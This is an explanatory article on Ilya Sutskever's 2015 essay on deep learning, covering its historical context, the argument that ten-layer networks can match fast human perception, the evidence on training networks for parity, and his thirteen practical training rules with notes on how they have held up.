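# Ilya Sutskever's 2015 essay "A Brief Overview of Deep Learning"

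## The essay and the state of deep learning in January 2015

*A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* is a 2015 essay by Ilya Sutskever on why large neural networks work and how to train them. Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, wrote it as a guest post for the blog of Yisong Yue, a machine-learning professor at the California Institute of Technology. He claims that a large network about ten layers deep can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, and that a simple training procedure can find such a network if there are enough labelled examples. He also gives thirteen pieces of practical advice, which he says cover everything one needs to know. The text can be dated from a passage near the end, where Sutskever gives his opinion of an unsolved problem "as of 8 Jan 2015".

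Sutskever completed his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2012 under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, then founded DNNresearch, which Google acquired, according to the biography in insideHPC's *Data Science 101* (2015). He later left Google to become research director of OpenAI, according to the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*. He wrote the essay for people who had heard about deep learning and were thinking of trying it. In it, he addressed the rumour that training a deep network was "black magic" and took years of experience. He wrote that experience helped, but that the pitfalls were few and well known, and that free software packages such as Torch and Theano made the details easy to learn.

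### Basic concepts

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, the output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is another adjustable number. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units that compute in parallel form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. A network's depth is its number of layers. Sutskever preferred the term "large deep neural network" (LDNN) to the vaguer "deep learning". He used it to mean a network of 10 to 20 layers, the range he thought the algorithms of the day could train.

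The weights determine what a network computes, so learning means searching for good weights. In supervised learning, the search uses examples paired with the correct output. Sutskever explained the idea on the podcast *Talking Machines*. To build a program that names the object in a photograph, one asks people to look at many photographs and write down what they see, then looks for the network that best imitates their answers. Robohub's *Talking Machines* (2015) dates the episode to 15 January, a week after the date in the essay, and Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* includes a transcript.

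The standard search method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The computer takes a small random batch of examples and measures the network's error on them, L. It then works out, for every weight w, how L would change if w rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this process with each batch. Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate all the slopes ∂L/∂w in one backward sweep through the layers.

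A low error on the training examples is of little use if the network fails on new ones. Overfitting means a large gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new ones. In the extreme case, a network would only have memorized its training photographs. Unsupervised learning means learning from data without labelled answers. Sutskever attached his date to this unsolved problem, which he called "completely mysterious and incomprehensible".

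### The field at the time

Sutskever opens by claiming that large deep networks held the best results in speech recognition, visual object recognition and several language tasks. He had contributed to the advance in object recognition in 2012, when he, Krizhevsky and Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight layers, and they trained it on 1.2 million labelled images. The correct label was missing from its top five answers for 17% of the test images. In an interview published in August 2015, Sutskever told David Beyer that these were "much better results than anyone else at the time" (Beyer, 2015, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*).

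Vision networks then grew deeper every year. These were convolutional networks, whose units each look at a small patch of the image and share the same weights. According to the essay, the best had 20 to 25 successive convolutional layers by January 2015. That exceeds the 10 to 20 layers in Sutskever's definition of an LDNN, and later in the essay he imagines solving object recognition with a 50-layer network. The numbers are loose, and he admitted to Beyer that the number of layers depends on how one counts, but the trend was real. In a 2015 survey of convolutional networks, Gu, Wang and colleagues noted that the winner of the 2015 ImageNet competition was about 20 times as deep as AlexNet.

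In speech recognition, Awni Hannun and colleagues had just presented Deep Speech, a system that replaced much of the traditional hand-designed processing with a trained network. Durusau (2014) reprinted their abstract in *DeepSpeech* on 19 December, asking half-jokingly whether "deep" was the new "big". Sutskever's own latest work was on machine translation. In 2014 he and two Google colleagues had trained a network to translate sentences from one language to another. On *Talking Machines* he played down the novelty, saying that the learning algorithm was the same as before and that the change to input and output sequences of varying length was "mainly a technicality".

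If the method was so simple, its long failure needs explaining, since neural networks had attracted great hopes in the 1980s too. Sutskever gives three reasons:

- Computers were slow, so networks were tiny, and tiny networks cannot perform well on anything.
- Datasets were small. Even if someone had managed to train a large network, the examples would not have held enough information to pin down its many weights.
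- Nobody knew how to train deep networks, and everyone was "very sure" that SGD could not do it.

The third reason combines a belief with a fact. On *Talking Machines* Sutskever described the years 2002 to 2006, when researchers thought that a network with ten hidden layers (layers between input and output) could not be trained. Their experiments supported this belief. When they started from random weights and ran backpropagation, they got nothing sensible. Sutskever attributed the failure to starting weights of the wrong size. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he was more sympathetic to the doubters. He said their scepticism was fairly rational, because neural networks "really did not work on anything" in those years and there were no benchmarks hard enough to settle the debate. He also explained the history a little differently, saying that the ideas had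 all been there but the field had lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would work.

### Where the idea came from

Sutskever traces his own conviction to 2010. Most researchers who wanted a deep network then used greedy layer-wise training, which trains one layer before adding the next. James Martens, who was working with Sutskever, invented the Hessian-free optimizer and used it to train all the layers of a ten-layer network together from scratch. "I thought this is it," Sutskever told Fridman. He connected the result with the brain. Neurons can fire only about ten times in 100 milliseconds, yet a person can recognize an object in that time, so ten layers might be enough for a network as well. He told Beyer that he had seen this reasoning in a paper from the early 1980s.

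The story supports the essay only indirectly, because Martens did not use SGD. His optimizer takes account of both the slope of the error and how that slope changes, so each step is better aimed but requires more computation. Microsoft's *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, the abstract of a talk from that period, presents it as the kind of sophisticated method that optimization specialists had often recommended for neural networks but never delivered. Sutskever used it to train a network that predicts the next character in a text. The 2010 result therefore proved that a deep network could learn from random starting weights, but not that plain SGD, the method the essay praises, was enough to train one.

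Sutskever says he was never very worried about that. He mainly doubted whether anyone had enough computing power to train a network big enough to convince others. Krizhevsky removed that doubt by writing very fast code for convolutions on graphics processors, when few people knew how to program them, and the two turned to ImageNet.

Most of the essay's content was circulating before Sutskever wrote it. He gave a public talk in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013. The data scientist Ben Lorica summarized it, along with a talk by Jeff Dean of Google, in Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*. Both speakers were confident that, with enough training data, large ten-layer networks could match people at any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds. Both also conceded that the excitement rested on empirical results. Lorica reported that eight to ten layers worked well in practice, but that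 there was little theory to explain why.

Lorica took his title from Sutskever's remark that there was a strong "oral tradition" in the training of deep networks. Practitioners passed on tricks, such as how to choose the settings of a training run, that were hard to learn from papers. The best way to learn them was to work beside someone experienced, and the alternative was a lot of trial and error. The practical half of the essay puts this tradition into writing. The tone had also changed since 2013, when Lorica's readers heard that they should find a mentor. Sutskever told Yue's readers that training is easy as long as they keep thirteen points in mind.

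### The argument in steps

Without its examples and asides, the essay's reasoning runs as follows.

1. A hard problem calls for a powerful model, one that would solve the problem under some setting of its weights. If no such setting exists, no learning algorithm can help.
2. The model must also be trainable, meaning that a practical procedure can find a good setting.
3. Large deep networks are powerful. Sutskever argues this from the theory of circuits and from the slowness of neurons (see "Why ten layers should match a tenth of a second of human thought").
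4. Large deep networks are trainable, because SGD works on them in practice, although no theorem guarantees it (see "Why training works, and the thirteen rules for doing it").
5. With enough labelled examples, a network that does well on the training data will also do well on new data (see "How much data a network needs, and how the essay relates to scaling").
6. Given a very large, high-quality labelled dataset and a very fast computer, one can therefore find a network that will solve the problem, "or at least come close to solving it".

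Guerzhoy (2016) used slides by Sutskever in *Overview*, for a machine-learning course at Toronto. The slides show that a model can meet one of the first two conditions, power and learnability, without meeting the other. The programming language Python is powerful because it can express any computation, but it is not learnable, since there was no learning algorithm that could take in a large set of inputs and outputs and produce the Python program connecting them. Deep networks meet both conditions, whereas networks with too few layers are learnable but not powerful, as is logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighs the inputs once.

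Steps 1 and 2 are nearly true by definition, and Sutskever calls them obvious. They are also only necessary conditions. A powerful, easily trained model can still fail by fitting every training example and getting new ones wrong. The conclusion therefore depends more on step 5 than the essay's closing summary suggests, since the summary covers that step only by mentioning "a very large high-quality dataset". Step 3 asserts only that good weights exist. People's ability to recognize a face at a glance may be evidence that some network could do the same, but it doesn't show how to find that network's weights or how many examples the search would take.

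Sutskever hedged the conclusion in places. He wrote that SGD will "probably" solve the problem if the network is large and deep, and admitted that nobody can tell in advance whether a deep network will solve a given problem, except by comparing it with a similar problem already solved. He was more confident in speech, telling Beyer that anyone who trains a very large and deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed".

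### Reception in 2015

The few recorded reactions from 2015 are friendly and brief. On 15 January, Arnold (2015), in *Deep Learning in 4000 Words*, recommended the essay to his blog's readers as unusually accessible. He quoted the three reasons for the earlier failures in full and credited the piece to "Cal Tech wonks", without naming Sutskever. An unsigned blog post of 12 March, *Ilya Sutskever's reveals net training secrets on Ysong Yue's blog!* (2015), valued the essay most for its practical advice on topics such as learning rates and initialization, which the blogger compared to a discussion of cooking methods rather than a dry recipe. The post also mentions that Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's best-known researchers, had left comments under the essay about support vector machines, an older learning method.

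The essay also found some use as teaching material. Xiu-Shen Wei, a doctoral student at Nanjing University, listed it second, after the AlexNet paper, in the references of his guide to training deep networks, *Must Know Tips/Tricks in Deep Neural Networks*. KDnuggets published a version of the guide in March 2016 as *Must Know Tips for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (Wei, 2016). The neuron-speed argument probably reached more people through the press than through Yue's blog, since Sutskever repeated it in a short magazine profile that year, Simonite's *Ilya Sutskever, 29*.

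Sutskever does not mention risks from AI in the essay, though the subject was in the news that week. On 11 January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, announced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Sutskever is listed as a signatory of the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), which does not show when he signed. His omission of the subject is therefore poor evidence of indifference, especially as he had set out only to explain how to get neural networks to work.

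## Why ten layers should match a tenth of a second of human thought

Sutskever gives four arguments that large deep networks are powerful, based on circuits, sorting, the slowness of neurons and the size of the brain. The argument from slow neurons matters most because it is the only one that can be used to estimate how many layers a task such as recognizing a face should need.

### Layers as steps of a computation

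Conventional statistical models learn simple patterns or clusters. Deep networks, Sutskever writes, learn a computation that is massively parallel but has only a modest number of steps. Any algorithm can be turned into a circuit with one layer for each time step, and a neural network can act as such a circuit. For example, a unit whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose weights are all 1 computes AND if it fires only when the sum reaches the number of inputs, and OR if it fires when the sum reaches 1. More layers therefore allow longer algorithms. Sutskever told Beyer that the parallel hardware makes a network fast and large, but that its power comes from depth, which he called "the sequential part".

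A network with a single hidden layer can also represent any function if it has one unit for every possible input, which makes it a lookup table. Such a network is impractically large, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Sutskever dismisses such solutions as "never ever going to be relevant in our limited physical universe". He claims that deep networks can solve hard problems at a manageable size.

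### Sorting with two hidden layers

Sutskever uses sorting as an example of what a few layers can do. A network with two hidden layers and a modest number of units can sort N numbers of N bits each. He found this so shocking that he trained a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers, which turned out to be easy. The theorem comes from *Depth Efficient Neural Networks for Division and Related Problems* (Siu, Bruck and colleagues, 1993), which proves that a threshold circuit of depth 3 (two hidden layers and an output layer) can do the sorting with a number of units that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of N. The paper also proves that no shallower circuit of polynomial size can.

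A threshold unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a limit. Here is one way to build the network for ten 6-bit numbers.

1. In the first hidden layer, 45 units compare the numbers, one unit for each pair. The bits of one number have weights 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the bits of the other have the same weights with a minus sign. The sum is the difference between the two numbers, and the unit fires if it is zero or more. Another 60 units copy the input bits.
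2. The comparisons that a number wins, from 0 to 9, give its rank. In the second hidden layer there is a unit for every combination of number, rank r and bit position, 600 in all. It fires if the number has won at least r comparisons and the bit is 1. One unit can check both conditions: the bit has weight 10, each win has weight 1, and the limit is r + 10.
3. Each output unit handles one bit of the number with rank r. For every number, it takes the unit for "rank at least r" and subtracts the unit for "rank at least r + 1". The difference is 1 only if the number has exactly rank r and its bit is 1. The output unit fires if the differences add up to 1.

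About 700 hidden units are enough. A Boolean circuit, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, does much worse because its gates cannot count how many inputs are on. Suppose a circuit must detect whether at least 15 of 30 inputs are on. A single threshold unit can do this, but a layer of AND gates feeding one OR gate needs a separate AND gate for each of the 155,117,520 possible sets of 15 inputs. Sorting includes this problem because, when thirty one-bit numbers are sorted from high to low, the fifteenth is 1 exactly when at least 15 of them are 1.

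Extra layers shrink the Boolean circuit, but the number needed grows with the length of the inputs. Siu and colleagues note that a Boolean circuit with polynomially many gates needs a depth that grows at least in proportion to log n / log log n just to multiply two n-bit numbers. Their comparison assumes that a threshold gate is about as hard to build as an AND gate. That is doubtful for hardware, but it doesn't matter here because every unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum anyway. The result shows that ten layers of such units can do a lot of computation, but not whether they can do enough for vision. Sutskever turned to the brain for evidence on that question.

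### Ten steps in a tenth of a second

Sutskever derives ten layers from the firing rate of neurons. A neuron that fires at most 100 times a second can fire only about ten times in 0.1 seconds. He adds that if even one person in the world could do some complex task in a split second, this would be convincing evidence that a network could do it too.

As stated, the inference has a gap. A neuron's firing rate does not limit how many neurons a signal can pass through. If each neuron in a chain passed the signal on within 1 millisecond, the signal would cross a hundred of them in 0.1 seconds, although each had fired only once. The limit comes from the delay at each stage:

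number of stages = time available ÷ delay per stage

Measurements of this delay still support the conclusion. Thorpe and Gautrais, in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*, note that neurons in the primate temporal lobe respond selectively to faces 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. By then the signal has passed through roughly ten stages. Nerve fibres within the cortex conduct at less than a metre per second, which leaves each stage only 5 to 10 milliseconds to compute. At 10 milliseconds per stage, 0.1 seconds is enough for ten stages. The firing rate gives the same number partly because the firing rate and the delay per stage both reflect how long a neuron needs to collect its inputs and fire.

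The number is approximate and depends on the sense and the task. *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing* (Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen, 2001) reports that people can categorize natural scenes after about 150 milliseconds of processing, which would allow 15 stages at 10 milliseconds each or 30 at 5. Hearing can be much faster. Neurons in a bat's auditory cortex respond 8 milliseconds after a sound begins, which leaves a couple of milliseconds per stage. At that speed, 0.1 seconds would allow about 50 stages.

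In their scene experiments, Thorpe and colleagues reported that people categorized completely new images as quickly as very familiar ones, and vehicles as quickly as animals. These results count against the idea that people perform these tasks so quickly only because they have prepared for them, with much of the computation done before timing begins.

The reasoning was more than thirty years old when Sutskever used it. The paper "from the early 80s" that he recalled is probably Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), which contains the argument. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues call it the hundred-step rule in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture in about half a second, and neurons take a few milliseconds per operation, so the brain must do the job in about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the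 time needed millions. The rule gives a hundred steps rather than Sutskever's ten because it allows more time for the task and less for each neuron.

Feldman used the rule to discard bad theories of the mind. His group designed networks by hand and saw learning as a way to improve a design, "not as a replacement for analysis and design". Sutskever was more optimistic. He concluded from the same premises that if the brain needs so few steps, a network of similar depth must be able to do the task, and that training can replace design.

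### Feedback loops

The brain has many connections that run backwards, from later stages to earlier ones, whereas a standard vision network runs only forwards. The argument still holds, because each trip round a loop takes time, so loops don't let the brain fit more steps into a tenth of a second. If a group of neurons with loops runs for ten steps, a network without loops can imitate it with ten copies of the group, each feeding the next. It needs up to ten times as many units, because it doesn't reuse them as the brain does, but still only ten layers.

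Treves (1997) reports that neurons carry nearly the same information in the first 50 milliseconds of their response as over 300 milliseconds, and that some researchers took this to rule out a role for feedback. Sutskever's argument does not need that stronger conclusion, and later work made it less plausible for difficult images. In 2019, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared primates with a vision network on 1,320 images and identified those that primates recognized easily but the network did not. In recordings from monkeys' temporal cortex, the object's identity became readable about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for the rest. Kar and colleagues attributed the delay to feedback. At 10 milliseconds per stage, the delay amounts to about three additional steps, and deeper networks predicted the late responses better than shallow ones.

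Dividing neural processing into separate steps is a simplification. When Thorpe and Gautrais simulated three layers of spiking neurons, neurons in later layers began to fire long before those in earlier layers had finished. The number of stages is therefore a rough measure of the computation rather than an exact design for a network.

### How much one neuron computes

A more serious objection is that a biological neuron may do far more in one step than an artificial unit. Sutskever acknowledges that real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less, so he calls his conclusion a plausible hypothesis and "not scientific fact".

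There is good evidence that biological neurons can be more powerful than artificial ones. An artificial threshold unit cannot compute XOR, that is, fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone would have to reach the threshold, which must be above zero or the unit would fire with no input. Both inputs together would therefore reach it too. But *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes branches of human neurons that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together.

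*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes an attempt to measure the difference, first published with two colleagues in 2021. Beniaguev took a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron, fed it random inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time, and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The first network to succeed had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the neuron's voltage. Five to eight layers were necessary. One hidden unit was enough to predict a textbook neuron model, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

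Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the activity of neighbouring connections. Without them, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the neuron.

If each of the ten steps needs five to eight layers, the network would have 50 to 80 layers instead of ten. That would have been a lot in January 2015, but the network that won the ImageNet competition later that year had 152. On this estimate, the objection raises the number of layers Sutskever needs but doesn't undermine his strategy.

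The estimate may be too low for people. Shapira and colleagues report that networks imitated human neurons less accurately than rat neurons at every depth tested. The estimate may also be too high, because a network can perform the same task as a brain without reproducing every spike of every neuron. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel predicted a neuron's average firing rate with only two layers. At two layers per step, ten steps become 20 layers.

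The type of network matters too. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents an artificial neuron with its own internal memory. This neuron matches the same kind of detailed model with a few thousand parameters, whereas the earlier networks needed millions. Some of the seven layers may therefore be needed because a network without memory is inefficient at representing a process that unfolds over time. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of these neurons to vary each neuron's complexity separately from the number of neurons, which is necessary to tell how much complex neurons gain over a larger number of simple ones.

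Other evidence suggests that neurons are weaker than artificial units. An artificial unit passes on a precise number, while a neuron in a fast chain has time for one spike at most. Thorpe and colleagues calculate that if the firing rate carries the information, one spike in 10 milliseconds is compatible with any true rate from 5 to 474 spikes a second, at 90% confidence. Signaling a rate of 100 to within 10 either way would take 281 neurons. They infer that the brain must use a better code, such as the order in which neurons fire. If so, the timing of spikes could give neurons an advantage again, as *Spiking Neurons have more Computational Power than Sigmoidal Neurons* argues on theoretical grounds.

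### The size of the brain

Ten layers would be no use if they had to be astronomically wide. Sutskever argues that the network "won't have to be exponentially large" because the brain isn't. Strictly speaking, "exponentially" describes how size grows with the input, so it can't apply to a single brain. But the brain is too small to be a lookup table. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so a table with one entry for each on-off pattern would need 2 to the power of a million entries, and the brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons. In 1987, Feldman and colleagues had used the same limit to rule out even a method that needs one unit for every pair of inputs, since a million inputs would require 10¹² units.

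The limit is a very loose guide for engineers, and Sutskever calls it "super-pessimistic". The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and each receives around 10,000 connections, according to Beniaguev. That makes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ connections, 2.7 million times the number of weights in AlexNet. If every neuron also needed a seven-layer network with 128 channels per layer, the total would be about 14 trillion channels. The estimate would be lower if neurons were noisy, because one artificial unit might then replace hundreds of them. The essay's more useful claim, that networks small enough for 2015 hardware could already perform superbly, is based on experience with such networks and doesn't follow from anything about the brain.

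### Tests on images

Within weeks of the essay, image networks beat a widely quoted human score. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the ImageNet competition, had found that one trained person made 5.1% errors on the same five-guess test on which AlexNet made 17%. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported 4.94% for their networks, and by December they had reached 3.57% with networks of up to 152 layers.

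This supports Sutskever's confidence in deep networks, but it is a poor test of the 0.1-second argument. The person took about a minute per image, and much of the difficulty was in telling apart similar categories, such as the many breeds of dog. A second person with less practice got 12% wrong. The winning networks were also much deeper than ten layers.

*Non-deep Networks* (2021) comes closer to the original claim. Ankit Goyal and colleagues built a network only 12 layers deep, using parallel branches to make up for the reduced depth. Its top prediction was correct for more than 80% of ImageNet images, better than the 152-layer network of 2015 originally achieved. So about ten layers can be enough for this task, although training techniques had improved a great deal since 2015.

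In 2023, David Mayo and colleagues showed people images for 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, in over 200,000 trials, and recorded how long a viewer needed to see each image to recognize it. People could recognize most images in the standard test sets after a brief glimpse. Networks did well on those images and worse on ones that needed a longer look, and larger networks had improved more on the easy images than on the hard ones. This is roughly the pattern Sutskever's argument predicts, but viewing time doesn't directly measure the number of steps, because the brain continues to process an image after it disappears.

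### Tasks that take longer

People's speed at a task is evidence that it needs few steps, so the argument doesn't cover tasks that take a person longer than a moment, such as planning a journey or proving a theorem. A ten-layer network might still be able to do them. Long division takes a person minutes, yet Siu and colleagues proved that a threshold circuit of depth 4 and polynomial size can divide. People are slow at arithmetic because their brains are not wired for it. Their slowness at a task is therefore only weak evidence that it needs many steps.

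Some tasks probably do need many steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. Such circuits can sort, multiply and divide. Most theorists believe that they cannot evaluate logical formulas with brackets nested to any depth, because the number of dependent steps grows with the formula. The limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model can take more steps by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. Sutskever had already predicted that models which "do even more computation will probably be very good".

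Evolution and years of experience have shaped the brain's connections, but nobody can read their strengths and copy them into a network as weights, even for split-second tasks. Sutskever writes only that "we simply need to find these weights".

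## Why training works, and the thirteen rules for doing it

Good weights are useful only if training can find them, and Sutskever admits that theory gave little reason to expect it could. The training error is a non-convex function of the weights. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A non-convex function can have many valleys and flat stretches, and SGD uses only the slope at the current weights. Finding the best weights is also NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general algorithm. Sutskever notes that this is true even for some networks with three hidden units, and the classic proof, by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, covers a network with only two hidden units and one output unit. "And yet, SGD just solves it in practice," he writes, and he calls this the main pillar of deep learning.

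The two facts are compatible because NP-hardness concerns finding the best weights for every possible dataset, while engineers need good weights for the datasets they care about. Ryan Adams, the co-host of *Talking Machines*, made a similar point in the interview that Interconnects transcribed when he said that airplanes and cars aren't the best possible machines either. This explains how SGD can succeed despite NP-hardness, but not why it actually does. Sutskever called the algorithm "fundamentally a heuristic".

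### Easy correlations first

Sutskever's own explanation is that real data contain easy correlations. The network, which he compares to "an opportunistic mountain climber", first learns the most obvious links between input and output and uses some hidden units to represent them. Those units let it detect subtler correlations, and the process repeats.

His evidence is an experiment on parity, a task with no easy correlations. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. He trained networks to compute parity for 25 bits and for 29, but never succeeded with 31. He said he was not claiming that 31 was impossible.

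Someone who knows 30 of the 31 bits still has to guess the answer, because the last bit can flip it. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity is the product x₁x₂…xₙ. The correlation between x₁ and the answer is the average of x₁ · x₁x₂…xₙ over all inputs. Since x₁² = 1, this equals the average of x₂…xₙ, which is zero. The same is true of every other bit, and therefore of every weighted sum of bits. Sutskever points out that a network is "mostly linear" when training starts, so it has no correlation with the answer to learn from.

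Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) confirmed the difficulty in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* by training networks on the parity of a secret subset of the bits. At around 30 bits, accuracy never rose above chance. They also proved why SGD fails on this problem. SGD relies on the gradient, the list of slopes ∂L/∂w. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the variance of the gradient across them is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G measures how strongly the output depends on the weights. For 30 bits, 2ⁿ is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct and can't guide the search. The proof applies to any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

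Nearly flat regions are a bigger obstacle than bad valleys. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a type of tree-shaped network for which the parity of all n bits creates no valleys of the usual troublesome kind. But from some half-learned states the way down is practically flat, because moving a small distance d lowers the error by only about d to the power n/2, or less. For 30 bits, a move of 0.1 would lower the error by something like 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵.

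The data do contain enough information to identify the secret subset, since Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even SGD can learn parities efficiently, given small batches and a specially constructed starting network.

These results show that learning fails without easy correlations, and tasks with intermediate steps provide evidence that having them helps. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several pictures of sloping lines and asked whether the number of upward slopes was odd or even. Networks learned much faster when they also received the correct slope of each line, and the advantage grew rapidly with the number of pictures. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks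 need about dᵏ⁻¹ training steps to learn the parity of k bits hidden among d. With d = 100, three bits would take about 10,000 steps. Revealing one intermediate result would reduce the task to two bits, which would take about 100 steps.

In 2022, Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proved a mathematical version of the hypothesis for two-layer networks. SGD can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ efficiently because each term adds one new variable to those already found. The last term alone is much harder to learn. But all these results concern artificial tasks, and nobody has proved that photographs or text have this staircase structure.

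One recent result fits the hypothesis less well. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a small transformer reliably learned 16-bit parity within 10,000 training steps when it trained on a fixed set of 8,000 examples, but it failed beyond 10 bits when every example was new.

### Would larger starting weights have helped?

Sutskever wondered in passing whether he should have started his parity networks with larger weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that the shape of the distribution of starting weights matters more than its size. They trained networks with three hidden layers on the parity of all 50 bits, well beyond Sutskever's limit. The networks succeeded when the starting weights were set to +1 or −1 with equal probability and then rescaled. Adding Gaussian noise to those weights reduced accuracy, and with enough noise the networks learned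 nothing. Abbe and colleagues kept the variance equal throughout, so size can't explain the difference.

Coin-toss weights work because each unit's weighted sum happens to determine the parity of the input. Suppose a unit has n inputs, its weights and inputs are all +1 or −1, and they disagree in m places. The weighted sum is then n − 2m, and whether m is odd or even gives the parity, apart from a reversal that is the same for every input. The next layer only has to extract the parity from the sum. Gaussian weights obscure this relationship, and Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with Gaussian weights needs exponentially many steps, at least for one simple measure of error.

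Larger Gaussian weights would therefore probably not have made Sutskever's experiment work. This is clearest for units that turn negative sums into zero, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten only multiplies its output by ten. He doesn't say which units he used.

### The thirteen rules

Two of Sutskever's thirteen rules concern recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that it can keep or erase.

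| Rule | Reason | Standing in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get a large, clean, representative dataset | The examples must determine the weights | Still essential, though labels matter less |
| 2. Give each input a mean of zero and a variance of one | Large average inputs make the weight updates large and correlated | Standard; networks now also rescale signals between layers |
| 3. Use batches of about 128 examples | Computers process batches far more efficiently than single examples | The principle holds, but large models use far bigger batches |
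| 4. Divide the gradient by the batch size | The learning rate then needs little change when the batch size changes | Standard; only roughly true for large changes |
| 5. Lower the learning rate when progress on held-out data stops | Smaller steps refine the solution and limit overfitting | Lowering is standard, usually on a schedule fixed in advance |
| 6. Keep each update at about a thousandth of the weights' size | Smaller updates are slow, larger ones unstable | Still a useful check |
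| 7. Choose the scale of the starting weights carefully | Signals can vanish or explode in deep networks | Still matters, but newer designs are more forgiving |
| 8. Limit the size of the gradient in recurrent networks | One huge gradient can ruin the training | Now common in transformers too |
| 9. Check hand-written gradients numerically | Mistakes are easy to make and hard to see | Seldom needed, since software derives gradients automatically |
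| 10. Start LSTM forget gates with large biases | The memory otherwise fades too fast | Valid, but transformers have replaced most LSTMs in language work |
| 11. Create extra examples by altering existing ones | More varied data reduce overfitting | Standard for images and speech |
| 12. Use dropout | Switching off random units during training reduces overfitting | Harmful when a language model sees its data only once |
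| 13. Average the predictions of ten networks | Different networks make different mistakes | Effective but costly; newly relevant where data are scarce |

Rule 10 gives the forget gate a large initial bias so that an LSTM retains its memory for longer. At each step, the LSTM multiplies its memory by the value of the forget gate, which starts near 0.5 when the weights are small. After ten steps, about a thousandth of the memory is left (0.5¹⁰). A bias of 5 raises the gate to 0.993, which preserves 93% over ten steps.

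### Initialization

On *Talking Machines*, Sutskever explained how the wrong starting weights had kept deep networks from learning. Each layer multiplies the signal by random weights, and if these are too small, the signal dies out before it reaches the output. SGD then has nothing to improve, because it can only strengthen an existing relationship between input and output. Weights that are too large make training unstable, and the "sweet spot" lies in between.

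To find it, consider a linear layer of n units whose weights have mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each unit adds up n randomly weighted inputs, which multiplies the signal's typical size by σ√n. After L layers, the factor is (σ√n)ᴸ. For 20 layers of 1,000 units, the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the weights | Factor per layer | Factor after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 1/10,000,000,000 |
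| 0.02 | 0.63 | about 1/10,000 |
| 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.58 | about 10,000 |

The backward sweep passes through the same weights, so the slopes for the early layers shrink or grow in a similar way.

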